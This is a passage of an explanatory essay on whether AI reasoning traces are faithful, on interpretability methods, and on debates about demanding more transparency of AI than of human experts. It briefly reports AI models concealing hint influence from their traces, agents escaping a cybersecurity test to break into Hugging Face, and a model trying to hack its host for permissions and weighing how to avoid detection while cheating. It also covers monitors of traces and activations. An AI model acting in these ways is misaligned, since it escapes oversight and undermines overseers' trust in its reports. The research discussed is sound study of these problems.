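Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test for reasoning traces in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they put several solved multiple-choice questions before the real one, with their options reordered so that the right answer always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the real question too. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The pattern never appeared in the traces, which contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

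The post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* defends traces against their critics, but it accepts that this experiment refutes the simplest picture, in which the question shapes the trace and the trace alone determines the answer. The bias changed the answers without appearing in any trace, so it must have affected them by another route.

Most later studies state the hint in plain words. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models with openly available weights. Suppose a model answers B to a physics question, then switches to D when the researcher asks again and adds that a Stanford professor of physics believes the answer is D. The model passes the test if its trace credits the professor, and fails if the trace offers only a calculation that ends at D. If the hint changes 150 answers and 105 of those traces acknowledge it, the model scores 105/150,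 or 70%.

The design resembles Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, but they could not tell which students the word pairs had influenced. With a model, researchers can compare the answers to each question with and without the hint. The model may still switch to the hinted option by chance, in which case a trace that omits the hint would be accurate. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a chance match is unlikely, and by planting wrong answers to questions the model otherwise gets right.

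### How often traces mention the hint

The best-known figures come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. Young reports that, in this study, traces acknowledged the hint in 25% of the relevant cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so a long trace is not evidence of full disclosure. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more, but their traces disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

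Young's newer models did better overall. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in their traces in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters a model uses per token hardly predicted it.

These percentages depend heavily on how the traces are scored. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 traces in more than one way. A lenient method searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and sent the remaining traces to a panel of three language models. A stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided for every trace whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The table gives the percentage of traces that passed.

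| Hint | Lenient method | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this answer | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| The model chose this answer before | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| Tags in the question give the answer | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 88.4 | 79.4 |
| All hints | 82.6 | 69.7 |

The methods' results differ most for the professor hint. In 883 of those 2,034 cases, the lenient method passed a trace that the strict judge failed, and the reverse happened only twice. For example, a trace might mention the professor's opinion, work through the problem and then present D as the result of the calculation. The strict standard seems better for deciding whether a trace is faithful, because the model gave a different answer without the professor's opinion. The lenient standard may be enough for a reader who only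 wants a warning that the hint was there.

The ranking of models also depends on the method. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the lenient method and seventh under the strict one. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the Anthropic study, but 94.8% and 74.8% under the two methods in Young's. Young's hints were also more explicit, and the provider may have updated the model between the studies, so the difference is not good evidence of progress.

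A sixth hint moved the target option to position A without adding any text. It was the closest to Turpin's original design, but it changed only 186 answers, and the published rates leave it out. Those rates therefore describe influences that a model can easily put into words. Acknowledgement also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

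Users of many products see the final answer but not the trace, and answers disclose much less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces in Young's study mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this to mean that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint. A simpler explanation is that the instructions told the models to select exactly one option, so there was little reason to discuss anything else. Either way, most people who read only the answers would not have learned about the hint.

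Another approach is to compare the traces behind opposite answers. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), pairs of traces from the same model were 96% as similar when the answers contradicted each other as when they agreed. GPT-4o was an exception. Its traces contained specific facts about a person in one condition and statements of ignorance in the other. The 96% figure is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, though, because two texts about the same person will share most of their content even if a single fact changes the answer.

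### Preferences in emails and notes

A professor's opinion in the question is hard to overlook, but AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks, also pick up information from emails, notes and browsing histories. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasoning traces of 15 open models, including some of the largest, disclose the influence of such information.

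One of their scenarios concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model also receives a clue to the user's political views, either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as a chain of emails, from which it has to infer the preference. The wording is the same whether the clue appears in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. The researchers then check whether the answer takes the user's side and, if it does, whether the trace contains an explicit decision to tailor the answer. Mentioning the user's views does not count on its own.

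All 15 models stated the decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when it was in the message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference.

A model that rarely follows the clues has little to disclose, so the researchers also calculated how often an answer matched the preference without any stated decision. If F is the share of answers that match and V is the share of those whose traces state the decision, this is

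F × (1 − V)

For example, if half the answers match and 30% of the matching ones come without a stated decision, the result is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15% of all cases. For every model, this figure was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for clues from tools.

Some of the matches may be coincidences. Each scenario comes in two versions with opposite preferences, so a model that ignored the clues and always took the same side would match half the time. Gema and colleagues limit this by counting only cases where the model took neither side when given no clue. But if clues from tools influence models less, more of the matches with tool clues will be coincidental, and in those cases the model has no decision to disclose. That could explain part of the gap.

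The researchers also tested whether reading the trace helps detect tailored answers. A monitoring model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated how far each answer catered to the user. Given one answer that followed a preference and one that did not, it rated the first higher between 71% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing the trace as well as the conversation and answer had improved this by only one or two points for clues in messages, and by no detectable amount for clues from tools. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained two to three points from the traces in every condition.

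Asking for more disclosure did not reliably help. When the researchers instructed the models to name the source of each piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer, the gap between tools and messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models disclosed less about clues in messages.

### Altering a step

The hint test looks for causes that a trace leaves out. A trace can also include steps that had no effect on the answer, and researchers look for these by changing a step and checking whether the answer moves. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, give an example in which a model simplifies

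sec x / sin x − sin x / cos x

The trace puts both terms over sin x cos x, reduces the result to cos²x / (sin x cos x), and arrives at cot x. It then repeats the same working as a check. The researchers altered numbers in this check, for instance changing 1/(cos x sin x) to 4/(cos x sin x). If the model relied on the check, these changes should have made it less confident in cot x. The researchers classed the check as decorative, meaning that it had almost no effect on the answer.

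To measure the effect, they stop the trace immediately after the step and add a phrase that makes the model state its final result. They record the probability of the answer that it gave after the full trace. One comparison is not enough, because a step may matter even though the earlier steps would have been sufficient without it, just as a verdict can have two sufficient causes. The researchers therefore repeat the comparison with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered as well. The score is

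½ (|P₁ − P₂| + |P₃ − P₄|)

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities with the step intact and altered when the earlier steps are intact, and P₃ and P₄ are the same two probabilities when the earlier steps are altered. Suppose that the four values are 0.98, 0.96, 0.50 and 0.10. The first comparison alone would make the step look almost useless, since altering it costs only two points. The second shows that it can raise the probability by 40 points when the other steps are unreliable, and the overall score is 0.21.

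Zhao and colleagues treat a step as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative by this measure, as were about 35% of the much larger Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* summarizes the finding as 30% to 60% of thinking steps having minimal effect. Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

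These percentages probably overstate how much of a trace has no effect on the answer. The model has to answer right after the step being tested, so a step that helps only later, such as choosing a method, may score close to zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can miss causal routes and that they designed it mainly for mathematics. If the model is already confident of its answer to an easy problem, no later step can make much difference. A decorative step can also be correct, as the check of cot x is, but a reader would be wrong to think that the model's confidence depended on that check.

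A model's mistakes can sometimes show that its written reasoning is incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a trace in which a model works out the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. The model miscalculates the third side as 16 cm, but later adds the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change, and gets the right perimeter of 30 cm. Following the written steps would have given 33 cm, so the model must have obtained the 13 in some way that the trace does not record.

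### When a model needs its trace

On some tasks, models are much more accurate when they write out their reasoning before answering. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) tested two small models on school-level word problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% when it had to answer immediately and 84.6% when it could write out its working first. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 19.8% and 89.2%, respectively.

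The hint test examines a different situation, because a model can copy a professor's answer without any written working. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites Google DeepMind research that found traces to be more faithful when the model cannot do the task without them. METR suggests treating the trace as a scratchpad for tasks that require memory or planning, rather than as a narrative of the model's reasoning. Its own experiments, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), suggest that traces may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, even if the traces omit some influences.

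The argument has limits. A stronger model may not need a trace for a task that a weaker model can do only with one. Trained models can also do some reasoning that the trace does not show, as Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda found in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

A trace could also be useful without meaning what it appears to mean. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares traces to the mumbling people do to jog their memory. He thinks the text makes the network more likely to retrieve something suitable from what it learned in training, and that the words themselves may matter little. Quanta Magazine reports that when his group replaced correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, performance on a formal reasoning task did not drop. A result from Mehrafarin and colleagues is consistent with his view. They copied a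 network's activations from a single point in a trace into a run without one, and activations from verbs led to the right answer about three times as often as activations from the numbers in the calculations.

Zhao and colleagues' results do not fit so well with the idea that traces only jog the network's memory. If that were all they did, changing a few digits in a step should hardly matter, because its topic and wording stay almost the same. But for a small model working on harder competition problems, 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, which means that small changes to the numbers greatly shifted the probability of the answer. In at least those steps, the network was using the content of the text. Traces may well contain both steps that jog the memory and steps whose content the network uses, and the two are often next to each other.

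Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects much of the sceptical research and told Quanta that a model "is reasoning like a human would". He attributes one set of negative results, from Apple, to a quirk of now-obsolete models. The researchers Quanta interviewed agreed that findings about small open models may not apply to the best commercial ones. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the companies withhold the raw traces that both kinds of test require.

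### What models can report about themselves

A model's explanation is not always guesswork, even when it comes without a reasoning trace. Young cites work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. But an outsider who knows which questions are difficult might predict this just as well.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and a second to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model predicted itself better, which suggests that it drew on something the records did not contain. It showed this advantage on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

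Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used a design much like policy capturing. They drew random weights for the features of options such as flats, and trained models to choose between the options using those weights. One model might learn to value quiet surroundings far more than natural light. The models could then report their weights with some accuracy, and further training made the reports more accurate. People in Nisbett and Bellows's job application experiment could have relied on common beliefs about what matters in a candidate, but such beliefs would not have helped these models, because the weights were random.

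A model can probably report a weight it applies in every choice more easily than the steps of a single calculation, because the weight is a lasting feature of the network that training on many choices has reinforced. Claude 3.5 Haiku was attempting the harder task when it explained how it added 36 and 59.

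## What examining the inside of a neural network adds

Researchers knew that Claude 3.5 Haiku had misdescribed how it did addition only because they could record what happened inside the network. Nobody can check a dermatologist's account of her own reasoning in this way.

### What researchers can do to a model but not to a doctor

A network's activations are numbers in a computer's memory, so researchers can save every one of them. They can run the same photograph through the network again and get the same activations, though with a language model they must also fix the random choice of tokens. They can make a thousand copies of the network and give each a slightly different photograph. They can also pause a run halfway, change one activation, and resume it to see how the result changes.

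A dermatologist who sees a photograph twice may remember her first answer, and there is no identical copy of her to test instead. The usual kind of brain scan measures blood flow, which lags seconds behind brain cell activity and combines the signals of many thousands of cells. Surgeons can stimulate a patch of brain during an operation, but they cannot set one cell to the level it would have had without the covering letter.

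*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out another advantage. Researchers can compare a network with a version that has random weights and so has learned nothing, but they have no equivalent comparison for a dermatologist.

Only people who have a neural network's weights can examine the inside of it. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

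### Looking for the ruler inside the classifier

The family doctor wanted to know whether the classifier relied on the lesion or on the ruler next to it. An engineer with access to the weights has two kinds of method. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) calls them observation, which leaves the network as it is, and intervention, which changes something.

Suppose the engineer starts by observing the network's activations on several hundred photographs. She finds a unit near the end whose activation is about 1 when the picture contains a ruler and about 0 when it does not. Another unit does the same for uneven borders. The network detects rulers, but it may not use that information in its output, because the next layer could multiply the ruler unit's activation by weights close to zero.

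To find out, she intervenes. In an invented classifier, the total for "malignant" exceeds the total for "benign" by

D = 1.2 × border + 3.2 × ruler − 2.2

and the program turns this into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᴰ). For a photograph with an uneven border and a ruler, D is 2.2 and the probability of "malignant" is 90%. The engineer reruns the photograph with the ruler unit set to 0, and the probability falls to 27%. She restores that unit, sets the border unit to 0 instead, and gets 73%. The classifier uses both, but the ruler matters more. A real network has no such short formula, but she does not need one, since she can change an activation and read off the new result.

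The engineer could have learned much the same by editing the ruler out of the photograph, as Nauta and colleagues did with coloured patches. But test pictures can only distinguish between processes that somebody has already thought of. If she looks inside the network, she can rank its units by how much altering each one changes the result, and then see which photographs activate the most important ones. She might discover that one of them responds to the texture of the surrounding skin, which nobody had suspected.

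The engineer's conclusions depend on whether she labelled the units correctly. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous unit in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If the ruler unit also responded to hairs on the skin, setting it to 0 would remove both signals, and she would attribute the whole effect to the ruler when part of it was due to hair.

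Networks can also contain backups. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through the simplest case, adapted here to the ruler. Two units, A and B, both switch to 1 when there is a ruler, and the network answers "malignant" if either of them is 1. If the engineer sets one unit to 0 for a picture with a ruler, the other is still 1 and the answer stays the same, so she may conclude that the unit she changed does nothing. But if she sets A to 1 for a picture without a ruler, the answer changes to "malignant", which reveals A's role. In a large network, backups may operate only in certain contexts, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions will expose them.

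### 45,543 accounts of one small network

We could quickly tell the two lamp chips apart by looking inside, because they carry different values halfway through. Méloux and colleagues investigated whether this also works for neural networks that have learned the lamp's rule, "exactly one of A and B". Their networks were small enough for a computer to search the possible explanations systematically. The network they describe in most detail has two inputs, two layers of three units each, and one output.

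The researchers first looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that can do its task alone. A program tested every candidate by removing all other units and connections and checking whether the part that remained still gave the right answers. It found 85 circuits that were always right.

A circuit shows where the computation could happen but not what each unit does. To find that out, the researchers needed a reading, which assigns a logical operation to every unit in the circuit. This is harder for a network than for a chip because activations are not limited to 0 and 1, so somebody has to decide which ones count as 1. Here is an invented unit with three possible cut-offs.

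| A | B | Activation | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 1.0 | Cut-off 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the lowest cut-off, the unit computes "A or B", with the middle one it copies B, and with the highest it computes "A and B". All three descriptions fit the activations, which are fully known.

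The readings of different units must also be consistent with each other. If a unit receives its input from two others, its operation must give the right value for every combination of values that the readings assign to those two. This rules out many combinations of readings, but three options for each of six units give 3⁶ = 729 to start with. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

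Researchers can also start with a formula and search the network for its intermediate steps. Suppose the formula is "(A or B) and not (A and B)", and they think a certain unit computes "A or B". They run the network with both switches down, but give this unit the activation it has when only A is up. According to the formula, the lamp should now light. The formula passes the test if the network's output matches its prediction after every such swap.

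This test is demanding, but more than one formula can pass it. Méloux and colleagues tried just two formulas on their small network. Both passed perfectly, and the researchers found 159 ways of matching them to the network's units.

Other networks gave similar results. As the number of units per layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the search that started from formulas. The true numbers are higher, because the program skipped the largest circuits in this comparison and left out readings in which several units together represent one step.

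### Does an explanation have to be unique?

These are toy networks, and a network with more units than it needs can contain spare mechanisms. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical rules at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as they added rules, up to four. A language model learns a very wide range of tasks, so it may have less spare capacity for each.

Size alone does not seem to solve the problem. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and examined only its last few layers, which have three units each. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced what those layers do. If the earlier layers contain even one working circuit, the whole network has at least that many. The researchers accept that large models may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

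Choosing the simplest explanation also failed to single out one account in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues doubt that anyone should reject a completely different explanation just because it involves one extra unit.

The figure of 45,543 overstates the disagreement for many purposes, because two accounts count as rivals even if they contain the same formula and differ only in which units compute it. All of them also predict the same behaviour from the lamp. Our engineer can establish that the ruler raises the probability of "malignant" without knowing which of a thousand circuits carries the signal.

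Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Similarly, physicists still use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

This reply works well for a hospital that wants to know what will happen in a clinic without rulers, provided that somebody has tested the explanation under those conditions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that explanations which fit the existing data equally well can disagree about new data. The reply is less useful for checking whether a model's stated reason is faithful, because that depends on which process actually took place. If the inside of the network fits both the stated reason and a rival explanation, a researcher who finds only the first match will wrongly think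 they have confirmed the stated reason.

### What a dead fish has to do with it

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 spots contain only noise, about 50 will pass a test with a 5% error rate.

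*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on neural networks has similar problems, because common methods can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. One such method is the probe, a simple program that learns to predict something from a network's activations, such as whether a film review is positive. When a probe succeeds, researchers may conclude too readily that the network itself has worked out whether the review is positive.

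The paper proposes a test. Researchers make B versions of the network with random weights, apply the same method to each, and count the number k that score at least as well as the real network. Then

p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

If none of 100 random versions scores as well as the real network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 30 do, p is 31/101, or about 0.31, and the real network's score is not unusual.

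When the test was applied to BERT, an older language model, probes for the mood of film reviews beat guessing in every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on random versions of the model. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed only in the middle layers.

A probe can succeed on a random network because random weights scramble the information in the text without erasing it. A review containing "awful" still produces different activations from one containing "wonderful", and the probe can learn to tell them apart. Similarly, a ruler's pixels are part of the lesion classifier's input, so a probe might well detect rulers even in an untrained classifier. Detecting a ruler from the activations is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses it.

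In another experiment, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's activations. Much of this information was already in the numbers that represent the place names before the first layer. But the probes did clearly better on the final layers than on random versions of those layers, so the trained layers had added something.

The test takes little compute, since 20 random versions are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05 without retraining the network. But the paper calls it a low bar. Passing shows that the trained network differs from a random one, and several incompatible explanations could all pass. When they do, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of just the one a method happened to find. It also reports that methods based on intervention can find explanations in random networks, so changing activations is not a complete safeguard.

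### Tools for large models in late 2026

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes two obstacles to reading a large network as a programmer reads code, which many researchers once hoped to do. Individual units take part in several unrelated jobs, and the weights can make parts of the network look strongly connected when they never work together in practice.

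A common way around the first obstacle is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, in the hope that each entry, or feature, will stand for one concept. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes the great excitement about the method in 2023 and the disappointment that followed. Different teams got different features from the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

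Features can still be useful when researchers intervene on them. Anthropic studied cases in which its model Claude Mythos Preview tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain more permissions. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active during these attempts. According to Astral Codex Ten, when researchers suppressed those features, the model became more aggressive, because it had been using them in thoughts such as "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it". An observer who saw only that the features were active during the attacks could easily have concluded that they caused the attacks.

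With a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, researchers can look for the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce later. If someone asks Claude for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the lens shows "France" inside the network, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside the network, the answer changed to China's currency. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the lens that discards many of its spurious readings.

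Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field gave up on individual units too early. Almost none of the last-layer units made sense in the image model that helped persuade researchers that units were too tangled to interpret. After later design improvements, with the same training data and model size, 99% to 100% of last-layer units are easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that units in language models can also be described concisely and that their activity is predictable. Cammarata calls the broader claim a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, we could know what each unit responds to without knowing how millions of them combine to produce an answer.

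Other researchers translate activations directly into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation (here a long list of numbers) into text, and a second copy to rebuild the numbers from that text alone. The reward increases as the rebuilt numbers get closer to the originals.

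This procedure does not reward the text for being true. Two people who agree that "the cat is nervous" stands for the number 7 can use the sentence to communicate that number perfectly, even if there is no cat. In practice the texts read like ordinary descriptions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they became more informative during training. But *How robust are natural language autoencoders* notes that Anthropic judged most of the texts' claims implausible.

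The translations have nevertheless led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* says the translations helped researchers find the training data responsible. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the translations described it as considering how to avoid detection. The first finding is easier to trust because researchers could check the training data directly. Claims about hidden intentions need a different kind of check, such as an intervention. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that Anthropic changed the model's output by editing some of the translations, which is causal evidence for those examples. It also warns that the translations can vary with the layer examined.

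Two leading teams have meanwhile lowered their ambitions. Google DeepMind's researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to more practical problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change, according to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). It used to aim for a full understanding of how models work, but now favours research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

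Written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. But the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

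## Is it a double standard to ask more transparency of AI than of experts?

In 2018, a committee of Britain's House of Lords concluded that nobody should use an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee added that this might mean delaying the use of neural networks. Judges, doctors and loan officers also affect people's lives, but they do not have to prove they can fully explain their judgement before they start work.

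Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, call this a double standard. The philosopher Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in three steps:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
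3. So it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject one of them. Hill's version is blunter than the original by Zerilli and colleagues, who support a legal right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions and say they want more transparency. But they object to demands that inspectors be able to trace a system's inner workings. They fear such a rule would keep the most capable systems out of courts, hospitals and banks, and favour simpler systems that make more mistakes.

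### Explaining decisions by beliefs and goals

Zerilli and colleagues base the first premise partly on evidence that people often misjudge what influenced them. They add that the law leaves much of a judge's reasoning unexamined. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was honest, because only the trial judge saw the witness. They can also review a judge's discretionary decisions only within narrow limits. A judge may also decide what outcome is fair first and then look for precedents to support it.

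They then ask what kind of explanation people need, and borrow an answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose Mary stays at home on Saturday night. A physicist could describe what the matter in her brain was doing, and a biologist could describe how the parts of her brain worked together. Dennett calls these approaches the physical stance and the design stance. Mary's friends would have no use for a list of her brain states. They would take the intentional stance, which explains behaviour by beliefs and goals: she wants to buy a home and thinks she spent too much last week.

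Zerilli and colleagues think that official decisions have the same structure as Mary's. A judge justifies a sentence by citing facts and aims, and nobody has ever required a judge to supply a design-level explanation. They conclude that explanations of algorithmic decisions should be given at the same level. For example, a car insurer's program could show a driver that her trips at night raised her estimated risk of an accident, that her long experience lowered it, and that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. Software can work this out by varying the inputs and checking how the output changes, without examining the network's internals.

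### Are people and AI equally opaque?

Whether this is a double standard depends on who is asking and what they want to know. An engineer with a neural network's weights can run tests on the network that nobody can run on a dermatologist. But a man refused a loan can't inspect the loan officer's brain or the bank's scoring program, so the two may be equally opaque to him.

In medicine, AI may be more transparent than experts. AMIE, a Google system that uses language models to talk with patients and plan their care, writes out its reasoning step by step and cites the clinical guidelines behind each recommendation. In a 2025 BMJ blog article, *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?*, Hazem Zohny argues that AMIE does this more systematically than most doctors, who rely heavily on intuitions they cannot explain. In a blinded comparison with simulated patients, AMIE's treatment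 recommendations matched the guidelines 89% to 93% of the time over three visits, against 75% to 81% for primary care physicians. Reviewers preferred AMIE's plan for themselves or their families in 42% of cases and the physician's in 8%.

These figures measure the quality of the plans, not transparency. Zohny accepts that AMIE's written reasoning may leave out what drove its answer, and puts more weight on the citations because a doctor can look them up. A citation helps a doctor check whether the plan is right, whatever caused the system to propose it. AMIE is therefore good evidence for the first premise if "transparent" means "easy to check", but much weaker evidence if it means "open about causes".

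Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that people are sometimes more transparent than AI because giving a reason changes how they behave afterwards. Suppose a recruiter tells her colleagues that she rejected an applicant because he lacked experience. Even if something else put her off, they may accuse her of inconsistency if she hires a beginner next week, so she has a motive to treat experience as important in later decisions. Her stated reason may then become true of those decisions, and other people can use it to predict them.

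Some evidence for this comes from follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments, in which people explained choices they had not made. When they chose between the same two faces again, they tended to pick the one they had given reasons for rather than the one they had first preferred. In another experiment, people received false feedback about their answers to a policy question. Many accepted it, and their opinions were still shifted a week later, especially if they had given reasons.

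Many AI explanations come from a second program that only observes the first. Peters imagines a network that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. The second program explains the network's predictions by age, but the network actually relies on ethnicity, which correlates with age in the records. That explanation will stay wrong unless a programmer notices, whereas a parole officer who claimed to go by age might start doing so.

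This is a real difference, but it does not help the rejected applicant, who wants to know why the recruiter turned him down. Acting consistently with her stated reason later cannot change why she rejected him, and it may even mislead him by making the false reason look true. People also have less cause to live up to their reasons when nobody can detect an inconsistency. Peters notes that accusations of inconsistency are fairly rare and infers that people usually do what their stated reasons imply. But most outsiders see only one decision. A defendant before the Israeli traffic judge who was so severe with absent Arab defendants could not have discovered the pattern from his own case.

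Reasoning models also make Peters's contrast less clear, since their traces can affect the answers that follow. But a trace doesn't affect the next user's case unless the developer stores it or trains the model on it. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and the argument supports this claim for experts who decide many similar cases while their colleagues observe them.

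### Why equal transparency may not be enough

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible. Since engineers can examine and redesign an algorithm more easily than a brain, this principle requires more transparency from algorithms. Similarly, a hospital that can easily record everything an infusion pump does has a good reason to do so, even though no nurse keeps such a record of her own actions. They also mention, without developing the point, that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy. That right might protect a judge from a mind-reading device even if one existed.

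Zerilli and colleagues partly allow for this reply. They think stricter rules for AI would probably be justified if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They saw no similar case for stricter rules on transparency because, as far as they knew, nobody had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. Günther and Kasirzadeh now argue that they could be, and Zohny argues something close to it. This complicates the double-standard argument, because as AI becomes easier to inspect, the first premise becomes more plausible, but asking for more transparency also becomes less burdensome, which weakens the second.

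Günther and Kasirzadeh describe two kinds of situation that call for a higher standard. One is a malfunction caused by the design. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after an automatic stability system pushed the plane's nose down. The system relied on a single sensor, which was faulty. On the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to correct it. That explanation doesn't help an engineer prevent the next crash, because it leaves out the reliance on one sensor.

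Zerilli and colleagues could answer that investigators treat people in much the same way. After a crash, investigators ask whether the pilot was ill or exhausted, as well as what the pilot believed. Günther and Kasirzadeh anticipate this reply with the example of a patient who shouts obscenities, which we explain by the patient's neurological disorder and not by a wish to insult anyone. They respond that such explanations are often unavailable for people, because nobody knows enough about how the brain produces beliefs and intentions. They add that people choose how to design an algorithm, and are therefore more responsible for what it does than for what other people do. The crash shows that design explanations are sometimes essential, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks, since engineers could identify the reliance on one sensor as soon as they looked.

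The other situation involves what Günther and Kasirzadeh call a "proper black box", a system to which nobody can attribute understandable beliefs. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures made up of 1,200 numbers, x₁ to x₁₂₀₀. One of the features that decides its answer is

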